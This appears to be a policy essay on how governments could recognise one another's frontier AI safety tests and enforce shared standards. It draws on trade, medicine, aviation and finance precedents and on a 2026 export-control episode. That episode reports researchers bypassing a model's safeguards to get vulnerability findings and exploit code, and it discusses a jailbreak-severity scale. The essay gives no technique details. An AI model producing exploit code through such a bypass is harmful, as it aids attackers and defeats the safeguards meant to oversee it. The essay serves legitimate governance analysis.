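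When the EU negotiated with Washington in the 1990s, the United States had no coordinated system for accrediting its laboratories. NIST created a programme to oversee them, as Nicolaidis and Shaffer recount. The EU also insisted that governments make the commitments, even where private bodies did the work. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face the same demand. However well the companies ran it, a foreign government would want a federal agency to sign the agreement and take responsibility for it.

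Under the 1998 agreement, the duty to accept results in a sector begins only once that sector's confidence-building phase has succeeded, rather than on signature. American and Korean testers could use this phase to test the same few models separately and watch each other's next trials.

They would also exchange reports, because a Korean official who receives only the figure "three points" cannot know that the testers gave the novices two days when the novices needed two weeks. Drug regulators had a similar problem. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blacked out commercial secrets in its factory inspection reports before sending them to Europe, until an agreement of 23 August 2017 let it send them in full.

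Finally, each side needs a way to stop accepting the other's results. A government that doubts a laboratory has to give its reasons in writing, and the laboratory can respond. If one committee cannot resolve the dispute within ten days and a second cannot resolve it in another ten, the doubting government can have the laboratory suspended. The laboratory's earlier results stay valid unless a regulator objects, for example on safety grounds. A regulator that finds a product may be dangerous can also ban it immediately and has 15 days to explain why.

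This emergency power would be essential for AI, because 20 days is most of the 30-day review period that Hassabis proposed. The power would do little about open-weight models, since people could already have downloaded them. For those models, a recognition agreement should give foreign governments time to object before release.

### The US–EU agreement in practice

American and European negotiators finished the agreement on 20 June 1997 and signed it on 18 May 1998, according to a joint progress report by the FDA, NIST and the European Commission. It covered six sectors. Chase and Pelkmans (2015), in *This time it's different*, report that only three ever worked: telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) and recreational boats. These accounted for a fifth of the trade the negotiators had hoped to cover. NIST still handles applications from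 American laboratories that want to assess equipment for the European market (NIST, *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*).

The other three sectors were electrical safety, medical devices and medicines. Trade officials had pushed for the agreement, but the FDA and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, would be held responsible for any accident. Nicolaidis and Shaffer write that both agencies obstructed the agreement where they thought it compromised their missions.

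The electrical part was also lopsided. It gave American manufacturers nothing, because they could already sell electrical goods in Europe without an independent test, and American laboratories stood to lose business to European ones. The EU suspended this part in 2003. Five years later it asked OSHA to accept declarations from European manufacturers instead. OSHA investigated for two years and concluded that the evidence did not show the European system was at least as safe as the American one.

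TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from an alliance of American and European consumer organisations, raised the more basic objection that countries should never recognise each other's product approvals. It argued that doing so would hand public authority to foreign regulators or private companies. It also warned that tying two countries' rules together makes both harder to improve. This matters especially for AI, where the tests may need to change every few months.

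Mutual recognition for medicines eventually recovered. In 2012, Congress gave the FDA authority to recognise foreign drug inspections, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2017). The FDA's *Europe Office* credits the new arrangement to five years of close collaboration. The FDA assessed each EU country separately and began accepting inspections from the first group on 1 November 2017. It recognised Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July, more than 21 years after the original agreement was signed. RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* explains that the agreement could have ended if the FDA had missed the deadline four days later.

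The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) describes what the EU and the US now accept from each other. They normally don't repeat each other's factory inspections, though both keep the right to inspect at any time. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of American-made medicines for people. The FDA did not finish assessing the European authorities for veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026, and vaccines for people are still not covered.

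The agreement covers how factories operate. The FDA and its European counterparts still decide separately whether a new drug is safe and effective. The equivalent for AI would be for a country to accept another country's audit of a developer, including the developer's security and incident reporting, but still decide for itself whether to allow a particular model.

AI institutes could probably move faster than the drug inspectors did. The EU has a single enforcer for general-purpose models, the AI Office, so the US would not have to assess 27 national authorities. But the inspectors already knew what a well-run factory looked like, whereas AI testers are still working out how to do some of their tests.

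### Common Criteria

Computer security agencies tried something closer to accepting one another's tests of the product itself. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries developed separate criteria for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, so a company that wanted to sell to several governments could face several evaluations. The countries merged their schemes into the Common Criteria in the 1990s, and in May 2000 a wider group agreed to accept one another's certificates.

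The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. At higher levels, evaluators examine the product's design and development more thoroughly. The 2000 arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4, but a narrower one took effect on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security agency (BSI), members now accept certificates up to EAL 2, or certificates that follow an agreed profile for a type of product.

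These profiles list the security requirements that products such as firewalls must meet and the checks that an evaluator must perform. The Common Criteria Management Committee, which represents the member countries, said in its *Vision Statement* that it wanted "comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results" and recognition at a level that the profiles could achieve in common. The more an evaluation depends on the evaluator's judgement, the harder it is for another country to know that its own laboratories would have reached the same result.

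The members publish and correct the detailed checks openly. In late 2025 the experts responsible for disk encryption asked the public to comment on changes to individual test steps, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Outsiders could not correct a secret AI test in this way.

A smaller group of European countries that knew one another's laboratories well continued to accept certificates at higher levels. Something similar seems likely for frontier AI. Many countries could accept automated hacking tests that follow a detailed common method, while only a few close partners would accept a long biological trial that relies on many judgement calls by the testers. But the automated tests are also the cheapest to repeat, so accepting another country's results would save the least money on the tests where agreement is easiest.

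### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

In aviation, Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, requires members to accept an airworthiness certificate from the country where the aircraft is registered, as long as that country's requirements meet the international minimum standards. Without this rule, an aircraft flying from Chicago to Nairobi might need separate approval from every country where it landed.

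Article 33 applies to individual aircraft, but regulators rely on separate agreements for new designs. Chase and Pelkmans write that by 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, had agreed to accept each other's certifications of Boeing and Airbus planes, even though their governments were fighting over subsidies to the two companies.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had approved the design and delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

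China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the plane's second crash, in March 2019. The EU did the same a day later, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still saying it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane the next day, 13 March. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, then told Boeing that it would review the design and approve the changes itself. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, and EASA did in January 2021. China didn't accept the changes until December 2021.

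The foreign regulators could take over because they had their own engineers. A government that accepts American AI tests and closes its own institute to save money would have nobody to take over after an accident. Article 33 also depends on an international minimum standard, which does not exist for frontier models.

### Google's reciprocity idea

In its white paper proposing a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), Google suggested that other governments sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that models the FARO had verified would be "automatically verified in reciprocal jurisdictions". Google gives little more detail. Thomas interprets the idea as a system in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals, and considers it the lasting solution to the problem of foreign models.

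Accepting the home country's results has several advantages. The home government has the best access to a model before release, and a company could release an important security update everywhere after one review. Recognition might also spread. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe a "contagion effect", in which companies outside an agreement press their own governments to join because their competitors have easier access to the market. If American and Japanese models needed only one test to enter both markets, Mistral would have reason to ask for the same treatment for French models.

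But Google's idea goes further than the medicines agreement, because governments would accept the decision to approve a product. At first they would have little evidence to support that decision, because the early audits would not examine the models themselves and Google wants the auditors to send their final reports confidentially to the FARO. Unless the reciprocity agreements provided otherwise, South Korea, for example, would automatically approve a model without having read the audit, which would have checked whether the company followed rules it had written itself.

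It would be safer for countries to recognise each other's test results first, and each other's approvals once the testers had a track record. Until then, Thomas would have the US body check foreign models itself. American cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the body had certified the version they wanted to provide.

### Leniency towards home companies

Under reciprocity, an American body would judge American companies, and the Chinese government would judge Chinese ones. Each would know that strict testing could reduce its own industry's sales, while much of the benefit would go to people abroad. Even an honest tester could give a national champion the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result.

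The best remedy is probably for the importing country to secretly choose some approved models and test them again. If South Korea retested one approved model in five, and American testers had been lenient with five models, the chance of retesting at least one of those five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. After ten lenient approvals it would be about 89%. South Korea would still need to look for a pattern over several models to distinguish leniency from ordinary measurement error.

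A regulator can buy a suspect radio in a shop and retest it, but it can't buy a closed AI model. Korean testers could use the model's public version, but they would need the developer's help to test it with the safeguards removed. The agreement should therefore guarantee access for retests and treat a refusal as grounds for suspending recognition. If the White House told developers to refuse Korean testers access, South Korea could then stop accepting American results.

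Past performance will be harder to judge for AI models than it was for cars or electrical goods. Chase and Pelkmans describe talks on car safety that failed after the American regulator studied features such as side doors and found that European cars were less safe. Disasters caused by AI models are too rare for such comparisons, so retests and near misses would have to provide most of the evidence.

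### Secret findings

A government that accepts a foreign result will want to see the evidence, but every extra copy of a dangerous finding gives spies another chance to steal it. If each of ten governments had a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The testing body could let a few cleared officials from partner countries read the full report on its premises instead of sending them copies. Everyone else would receive the score, its margin of error, the method and a statement from those officials that the evidence supported the result. This would fit the three levels of disclosure that Nguyen and colleagues proposed. Nguyen and colleagues also want a small group of cleared intelligence staff to tell the testers what they know about threats, which would help improve the tests without the government writing them.

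Allies that already exchange intelligence could accept one another's test results fairly easily. The same arrangement would not work between the United States and China, or for most governments in Africa and Latin America. The 1998 US–EU mutual recognition agreement had a separate annex for each sector, so the telecoms annex could succeed even though the electrical safety annex failed. An AI agreement could likewise have one annex for each risk. Tests of whether agents deceive their users contain fewer dangerous details than biological tests, so many more countries could join that annex.

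### Countries with no frontier developer

Kenya has no frontier company whose models it could test in exchange for American results. American developers can already sell in Kenya without passing a safety test, so they have as little reason to press for an agreement as American makers of electrical goods had in 1998. Rich countries have also been reluctant to make recognition agreements with poorer ones because they doubt the poorer countries' regulatory systems, as Nicolaidis and Shaffer note.

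The Common Criteria arrangement sensibly lets some members use certificates without issuing them. A country that only uses certificates does not need an approved laboratory, so the other members have much less to check before letting it in. Cyprus joined as a "certificate consuming" member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria.

An AI arrangement could offer these countries the same kind of membership, with a right to the reports, a say in which tests to run and a way to challenge a result. They would also contribute to the testing. In the institutes' joint tests, Kenyan reviewers found a weakness in Kiswahili answers that an American laboratory might well have missed.

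Thomas suggests that the US supervisor test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it has cleared. He designed the registry for American companies that deploy foreign models, but if the supervisor published it, any hospital in the world could consult it before installing a model. The hospital would still have to check that nobody had altered its copy.

### Models that change after approval

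The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator can miss changes to a product it is reviewing. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later found that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the system had changed. A regulator abroad was even less likely to know. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards or add a tool in an afternoon.

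Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at a single point in time. The medicines agreement supports this to some extent, since regulators accept factory inspections under it. But according to EMA, every batch of medicine imported under the agreement should also come with a certificate, signed by the person responsible for releasing it, that the batch meets the terms of the medicine's approval.

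AI developers could do the same for each version of a model. A named official at the company would sign a statement that identified the version, listed the changes since the last full test and confirmed that none of them required a new test. Foreign governments would receive the statement at the same time as the home tester. Recognition would lapse automatically if the company missed a statement, and could be withdrawn if a statement was false. A dishonest company could still hide a change, but one person would be clearly responsible.

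### Different legal aims

Governments that trust each other's laboratories may still want different risks tested. The EU's code covers harmful manipulation, for example, but Google's plan for the FARO does not. Tech Policy Press's *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Automatic recognition of test results would extend that definition to every country that signed the agreement.

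A country can avoid this by accepting results only for risks that both governments want tested and adding its own tests for the rest. The EU could accept American test results on hacking and run its own test for manipulation. A developer would save less time than under full reciprocity, but the EU would keep all of its protections.

When governments share an aim, agreeing on the rules first makes recognition much easier. The United States and the EU made a separate agreement on 49 types of marine equipment in 2004, after the IMO had brought their safety rules close together. Chase and Pelkmans report that it works well. They also cite an OECD agreement under which countries accept one another's safety data on chemicals, although it took decades to reach. The institute network's work on common testing methods could help countries reach a similar agreement on AI.

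### What trade law and the AI Act require

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which directs members to use relevant international standards, also requires them to give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's regulations as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those regulations achieve the aims of their own. Members must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, if the foreign procedures give them as much assurance as their own. Accreditation under international guides counts as evidence that a laboratory is competent, but a government can still reject a result it has good reason to doubt.

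The United States and the EU also disagree about which standards count as international. The EU uses the term for standards from established bodies such as ISO and the IEC, while the United States uses it much more broadly, according to Chase and Pelkmans. American officials might therefore argue that a method from another group of experts deserves the same legal weight as an ISO standard, and European officials would probably reject that.

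The agreement excludes services, so it probably does not cover most uses of frontier models, though it would apply to rules for a surgical robot with a model inside. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify because WTO members have never settled whether digital downloads are goods or services.

Services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Article VII lets a country recognise another's licences or certificates for companies that provide services, so it would fit an audit of a developer better than a test of a model. A country that recognises one partner must give other interested members an adequate chance to negotiate to join or to show that their own certificates deserve recognition too. If the United States and Britain recognised each other's audits, China could therefore ask for an opportunity to show that its audits were as good. The two countries could still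 refuse if the evidence was poor, and both treaties allow measures to protect national security.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of "notified bodies", the independent organisations that certify some products under EU law. Under the Act, notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models give notified bodies no role and rely on the developer's own evaluations and supervision by the AI Office. An agreement under Article 39 might therefore let an American laboratory certify a face-recognition product built on a frontier model, but not the model itself.

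The AI Office could still read an American evaluation and decide how much weight to give it, which may be enough for now. The EU would probably need to amend the Act or negotiate a new agreement to legally bind itself to accept such evaluations.

### One test or two

Ten countries would need 45 two-way agreements to recognise one another's results, and an eleventh country would have to negotiate ten more. A single joint agreement would replace them all and require fewer assessments. Under two-way agreements, each country would assess nine foreign testers, making 90 assessments in total, whereas under a joint agreement one international team could assess each tester once on behalf of everyone. However, a large group may only be able to agree on recognising less demanding tests, as the Common Criteria members found.

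A country that accepts another's test result without running its own test saves time and money, but it also loses a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose each country's tester misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the testers work independently, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so a country that relies on the first result alone is ten times as likely to let the model in.

However, two testers who use the same method will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of each tester's misses come from a flaw in the shared method, so that 5% of dangerous models get past everyone. Each tester then misses about 5.3% of the rest, and the chance that two testers both miss a dangerous model is

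0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3%. The table compares three arrangements for ten countries. It assumes that each test also wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, and that those errors are independent.

| Who tests each model | Every test misses a danger, if testers err independently | Every test misses a danger, if half the misses come from a shared flaw | At least one test wrongly fails a safe model |
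|---|---|---|---|
| Home country only | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Home country and one other | 1% | 5.3% | about 10% |
| All ten countries | almost never | 5% | about 40% |

If the testers share a flaw, the third through tenth tests hardly help to find dangerous models, but they greatly increase the chance that some country will reject a safe one. The second test helps much more if it uses a different method, such as an expert attack on the safeguards alongside the trial with novices. Using different methods makes the results harder to compare, so the countries would need to agree in advance on what to do if only one test indicated danger.

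If a partner country independently retested only one model in five, the overall chance of missing a danger would fall from 10% to just 8.2%. Occasional retests are a good way to keep the home tester honest, but they are a poor substitute for a second test of every model that could help someone make a pathogen.

For the most severe risks, the home tester and one other member could examine each model at the same time, and the other eight countries could accept the combined result. With 20 new frontier models a year, that would take 40 full tests, compared with 200 if each of the ten countries ran its own.

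## Making the standard binding across borders

Forty careful tests a year would change very little if a developer that failed one could release its model anyway. The table lists ways governments can try to prevent this, ordered roughly from weak (asking for a promise) to strong (sending inspectors). Each works only if somebody notices that a company or country has broken the rules.

| Means | Who applies it | To whom | How a breach comes to light |
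|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company | Itself | Whistleblowers, journalists or the company's own reports |
| Audit | An auditor, usually hired by the company | The company | The auditor finds it, if it falls within the agreed scope |
| Government purchasing | Ministries, public hospitals, armed forces | Suppliers that want the contract | Tests on delivery and inspection rights in the contract |
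| Market access condition | A regulator where the model is on sale | Anyone who sells there | A missing certificate, retests, incident reports, complaints from rivals |
| Export control | The government of the country that makes the model or the chips | Developers, chip makers and their foreign customers | Licence applications, shipping records and identity checks |
| Treaty verification | An international body and its member states | Governments | Reviews of national regulators, visits to data centers and registers of chips |

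### Promises and audits

In July 2023 the Biden administration published voluntary commitments by AI companies, including internal and external security testing. They seem to have done some good. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes progress on testing and cybersecurity, though the companies might have done that work anyway. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said they would. A foreign government that had relied on the others would have had nowhere to bring a complaint.

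The White House Accord adds outside auditors to the promises, but it puts no agency in charge of supervision and does not specify what the auditors must test, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord also doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the auditor never looked at the worst risks, and still keep its promise.

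Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI audits, and some of her proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would probably help established firms like hers. The gap she identifies is real, though, as anyone can confirm by reading the one-page Accord. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. Qualifications that suited accounting and cybersecurity firms too well could shut out small research groups that know more about dangerous capabilities.

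Without written qualifications for auditors, politics may decide which ones are hired. Trump administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to testing models, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Eastland also reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A company could pass over a competent auditor to avoid annoying the White House.

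A short set of rules would fix much of this. The rules could bar firms that recently advised a developer on safety from auditing it, list the risks every audit must cover, and require auditors to publish what they left out. But auditors can only report problems, so someone else has to penalize developers that ignore the reports.

### Buying power and market access

Governments are large customers, so they can set conditions on what they buy without passing regulation. Thomas suggests that the US executive branch buy only from developers that comply with standards approved by CAISI, which it could do before Congress passes a law. He also thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The exemption would address the antitrust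 risk that the Accord's signatories run when they meet to write standards.

A ministry in Nairobi and an agency in Washington could require the same test in their contracts. But a developer can turn down those contracts and keep selling to everyone else. If governments account for 3% of its sales, their refusal to buy puts only that 3% at risk.

A market access condition puts all of a developer's sales in the country at risk. It also makes selling a model without a certificate very easy to notice, because anyone can see that the model is on sale. Cheating during the test is much harder to spot, so Thomas would have examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, audit a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Most disputes would go to a process that aims to fix the problem. A borderline model might need extra tests and a repeat offender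 stricter monitoring, while the government supervisor would reserve suspensions and large fines for major violations. The milder measures are useful because a regulator that can only impose bans will hesitate to act.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year can make an extra $1 billion in profit by releasing a model before its safety tests are finished. The EU's maximum fine for a breach like this is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million. If the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, the fine costs the company $300 million on average, so releasing early leaves it $700 million better off. Even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine would not deter it, because it would still gain $400 million.

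For a penalty to deter a company that cares only about money, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed the gain. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to be more than $2 billion, or 10% of turnover. The table compares some alternatives, on the assumption that the model earns $500 million in profit a month and that one discovery would lead all four markets to impose a fine.

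| Penalty | Cost if caught | Average cost at 50% detection | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% fine | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | No |
| 3% fine, and the company gives up its $1 billion gain | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| 3% fine and a three-month suspension | $2.1 billion | $1.05 billion | Barely |
| 3% fine in each of four markets | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 12% fine | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |

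Better detection would greatly reduce the penalties needed to deter violations. Once the chance of detection exceeds 62.5%, taking away the gain and adding a 3% fine is enough. At 90%, the suspension only has to last a little over a month. Funding inspectors and whistleblower rewards may therefore be more worthwhile than fighting to raise the maximum fine.

Suspension costs the company more when the model is more profitable, so nobody has to estimate what the company gained by cheating. It also removes the danger until the tests are finished. But it harms customers too, including any hospital that has built its software around the model. Fines in four markets would spare the customers, though the company would argue, with some justification, that it was paying four times for one offence.

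None of these penalties would work if the company thought an early release would win it a race worth $10 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion, the company's entire annual turnover. For stakes like that, a regulator has to be able to block the release. It could also make the decision to release early risky for individuals. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who sign off on a developer's evaluations might need a licence, which they could presumably lose for signing off on a false evaluation.

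### The Fable 5 restrictions

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can cut off access to a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

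The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It turned out that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration.

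Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose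 the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to DW.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's best case. If officials believed that a trick could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to cut off access immediately and settle the technical argument afterwards, since attacks might have happened during even a week of consultation. This is a good argument for having an emergency power, but a less convincing defence of how the government used this one, because, according to Anthropic, models that could do the same thing stayed available.

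Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It also admits that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards) is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
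- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic benefits from a scale under which its own product would have been spared. But with an agreed scale, a court or a foreign government could at least have disputed the score. In June, users abroad lost the model because of a finding they could not read. A developer in France or South Korea could not have learned from the order how to avoid a similar one.

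The legal basis is shaky too. Fable 5's users receive its answers but never its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore doubts that access to a model counts as an export. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers, but the essay finds this a considerable stretch. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenges the order. If other countries relied on this power to enforce a shared standard, they could lose it through an American court ruling.

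The Fable 5 order suggests that export controls can work even without physical chokepoints. Anthropic's models ran on servers that the company or its partners controlled, so a single letter was enough to get them switched off worldwide within hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. That is right about open-weight models, which can't be switched off this way.

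Other developers probably took notice of the order. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as commercially costly, though it gives no figure. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that later in June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at first. Sam Altman said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers."

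### Penalties from outside in aviation, shipping and finance

Aviation has combined an international standard with national penalties for more than 30 years. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and accident investigations, but it cannot ground aircraft or fine anyone. According to ICAO, by January 2025 it had carried out audits or related checks in 187 countries, which oversee 99% of international air traffic.

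Audits alone have left large gaps in implementation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts average implementation at 68.67% in its 2022–2024 audit work, a quarter of a century after the programme began. Resolving safety problems that a government had already found was one of the weakest areas, at 57.14%.

The United States adds a penalty. Its aviation regulator, the FAA, set up procedures in 1992 for examining how other countries supervise aviation safety, and in 1994 for publishing the results, according to FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). The FAA assesses countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. It judges them by ICAO's standards rather than its own rules, according to AviTrader (2023).

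A country that meets the standards gets Category 1. One that does not, for example because it lacks the necessary laws or enough trained inspectors, gets Category 2. Its airlines can continue their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance, but they can add new ones only with aircraft and crews hired from a properly supervised airline. According to FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines with no existing service can start one only in the same way.

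This gives the airlines a strong reason to press their own government for better supervision, and some countries regain Category 1, as Mexico did in September 2023. Israel had also been in Category 2, and its upgrade let its airlines add flights and carry American airlines' flight codes again, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. Other countries stay in Category 2 for longer or lose a Category 1 rating they had held for years. Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996 when the FAA downgraded it after an assessment that began in October 2018, as Flight Safety Foundation reports, and Bangladesh was in Category 2 in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). These cases don't prove that the ranking caused the improvements, because governments also have other reasons to want safe airlines. The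 downgrade of Israel, a close ally, suggests that the ratings don't simply follow American foreign policy.

An FAA rating depends on the FAA's judgment, and the agency missed how dangerous the 737 MAX had become. But other countries can make their own decisions. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed in the Sinai desert, Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian airport the plane had left. Trager and colleagues note that, under its aviation law, China accepts foreign crew licences only if they were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. So China already accepts this kind of enforcement in aviation.

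Shipping works in a similar way. The IMO audits countries but has no power to punish them. Instead, inspectors in foreign ports can penalize ships by detaining them or turning them away. Even ships from countries that follow the rules may face costly inspections and delays after dealing with a port that doesn't, which gives shipowners a reason to avoid that port. The National Research Council gave inspections part of the credit for the early fall in oil spills in US waters, which is some evidence that they work.

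The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering and terrorist financing, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or a "black" list. Its evaluators check whether a country has the right laws, then judge whether those laws work in practice against 11 outcomes. The FATF cannot fine a country. Most of the damage comes from banks and governments elsewhere, which treat the country's customers as riskier and check their payments more closely. A foreign bank may take weeks to process a payment for an honest exporter in a listed country, and the exporter can blame its own government for the delay.

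It is hard to measure what the lists achieve, because a country with weak controls might lose foreign business even without being listed. Trager and colleagues rely on a broader study of international treaties, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement tied to trade or finance did better. This supports the general approach, although governments may attach trade penalties mainly to the agreements they already care about most.

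### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries follows this pattern. A new International AI Organization would issue the certificates, and each country's own regulator would deal with the companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the minimum standards in its law and show that it could enforce them. Proof of enforcement matters because a government could copy Australia's planned rules word for word without hiring any engineers to apply them.

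In the version they sketch, national regulators would license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold
- companies that use large amounts of computing power for training
- data centers with more than about 1,000 specialised chips

A data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer and would have to report when a customer trained a frontier model. The regulator could then check whether a training run had used the hardware the developer declared. The computing threshold was expected to change as training became more efficient.

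Under the proposal, certified countries could ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Normally, every government would like another to bear the cost of punishing a violator. With this requirement, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to prevent it.

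Using national regulators would also reduce the fear of espionage, because international inspectors would not need to examine the models themselves. A country with few specialists, such as Kenya, could have the organisation monitor companies for it. States that sell chips could promise not to supply a customer that another member had refused, as members of existing export control groups do.

The import ban would be very hard to apply as widely as Trager and colleagues intended, because a customs officer inspecting a car's brakes cannot see which model helped an engineer design them. A ban on selling the models themselves, and on services that openly use them, would be more realistic. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that if an important market left the agreement, others might drop the compulsory trade restrictions or leave too. They warn that the great powers share fewer interests in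 AI than in aviation and nuclear power.

Three years later no such organisation exists. The closest successor is Sam Altman's proposed US-led forum, which would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The United States would both lead the forum and be home to most of its suppliers, so it is far easier to imagine the forum refusing a certificate to Costa Rica than to the United States. The leaders behind the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models have not agreed on country certificates or trade penalties either.

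### Open-weight models

A foreign developer that gives its model away may have no local sales to lose, and penalizing it cannot bring back the copies. Thomas would therefore make his registry of cleared models binding on companies that deploy open-weight models in the United States. Each company would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained its copy to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities. If a model failed its test, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test.

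A bank or hospital would have good reason to obey, because auditors already examine its software. An unaltered copy would be easy to check, because its digital fingerprint would match the one on the registry. But many companies retrain models for innocent reasons, and retraining changes the fingerprint, so the regulator would have to rely on the attestation or test the new version.

A criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware would ignore the standard. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so rules for large data centers would catch few such users. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, governments can act reliably only before its release, and only the developer's own government can easily do so. Other countries could give that government a reason to act by making tests of open-weight models part of its certification.

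### Foreign models in the cloud

Closed models are easier to control because users have to reach them through a company's servers. Thomas's certification rule for foreign models would cover cloud companies, resellers and other businesses. A regulator could find most violations by reading the cloud companies' public catalogues. The threat of enforcement would be credible because a large American host has far more to lose than its sales of one foreign model.

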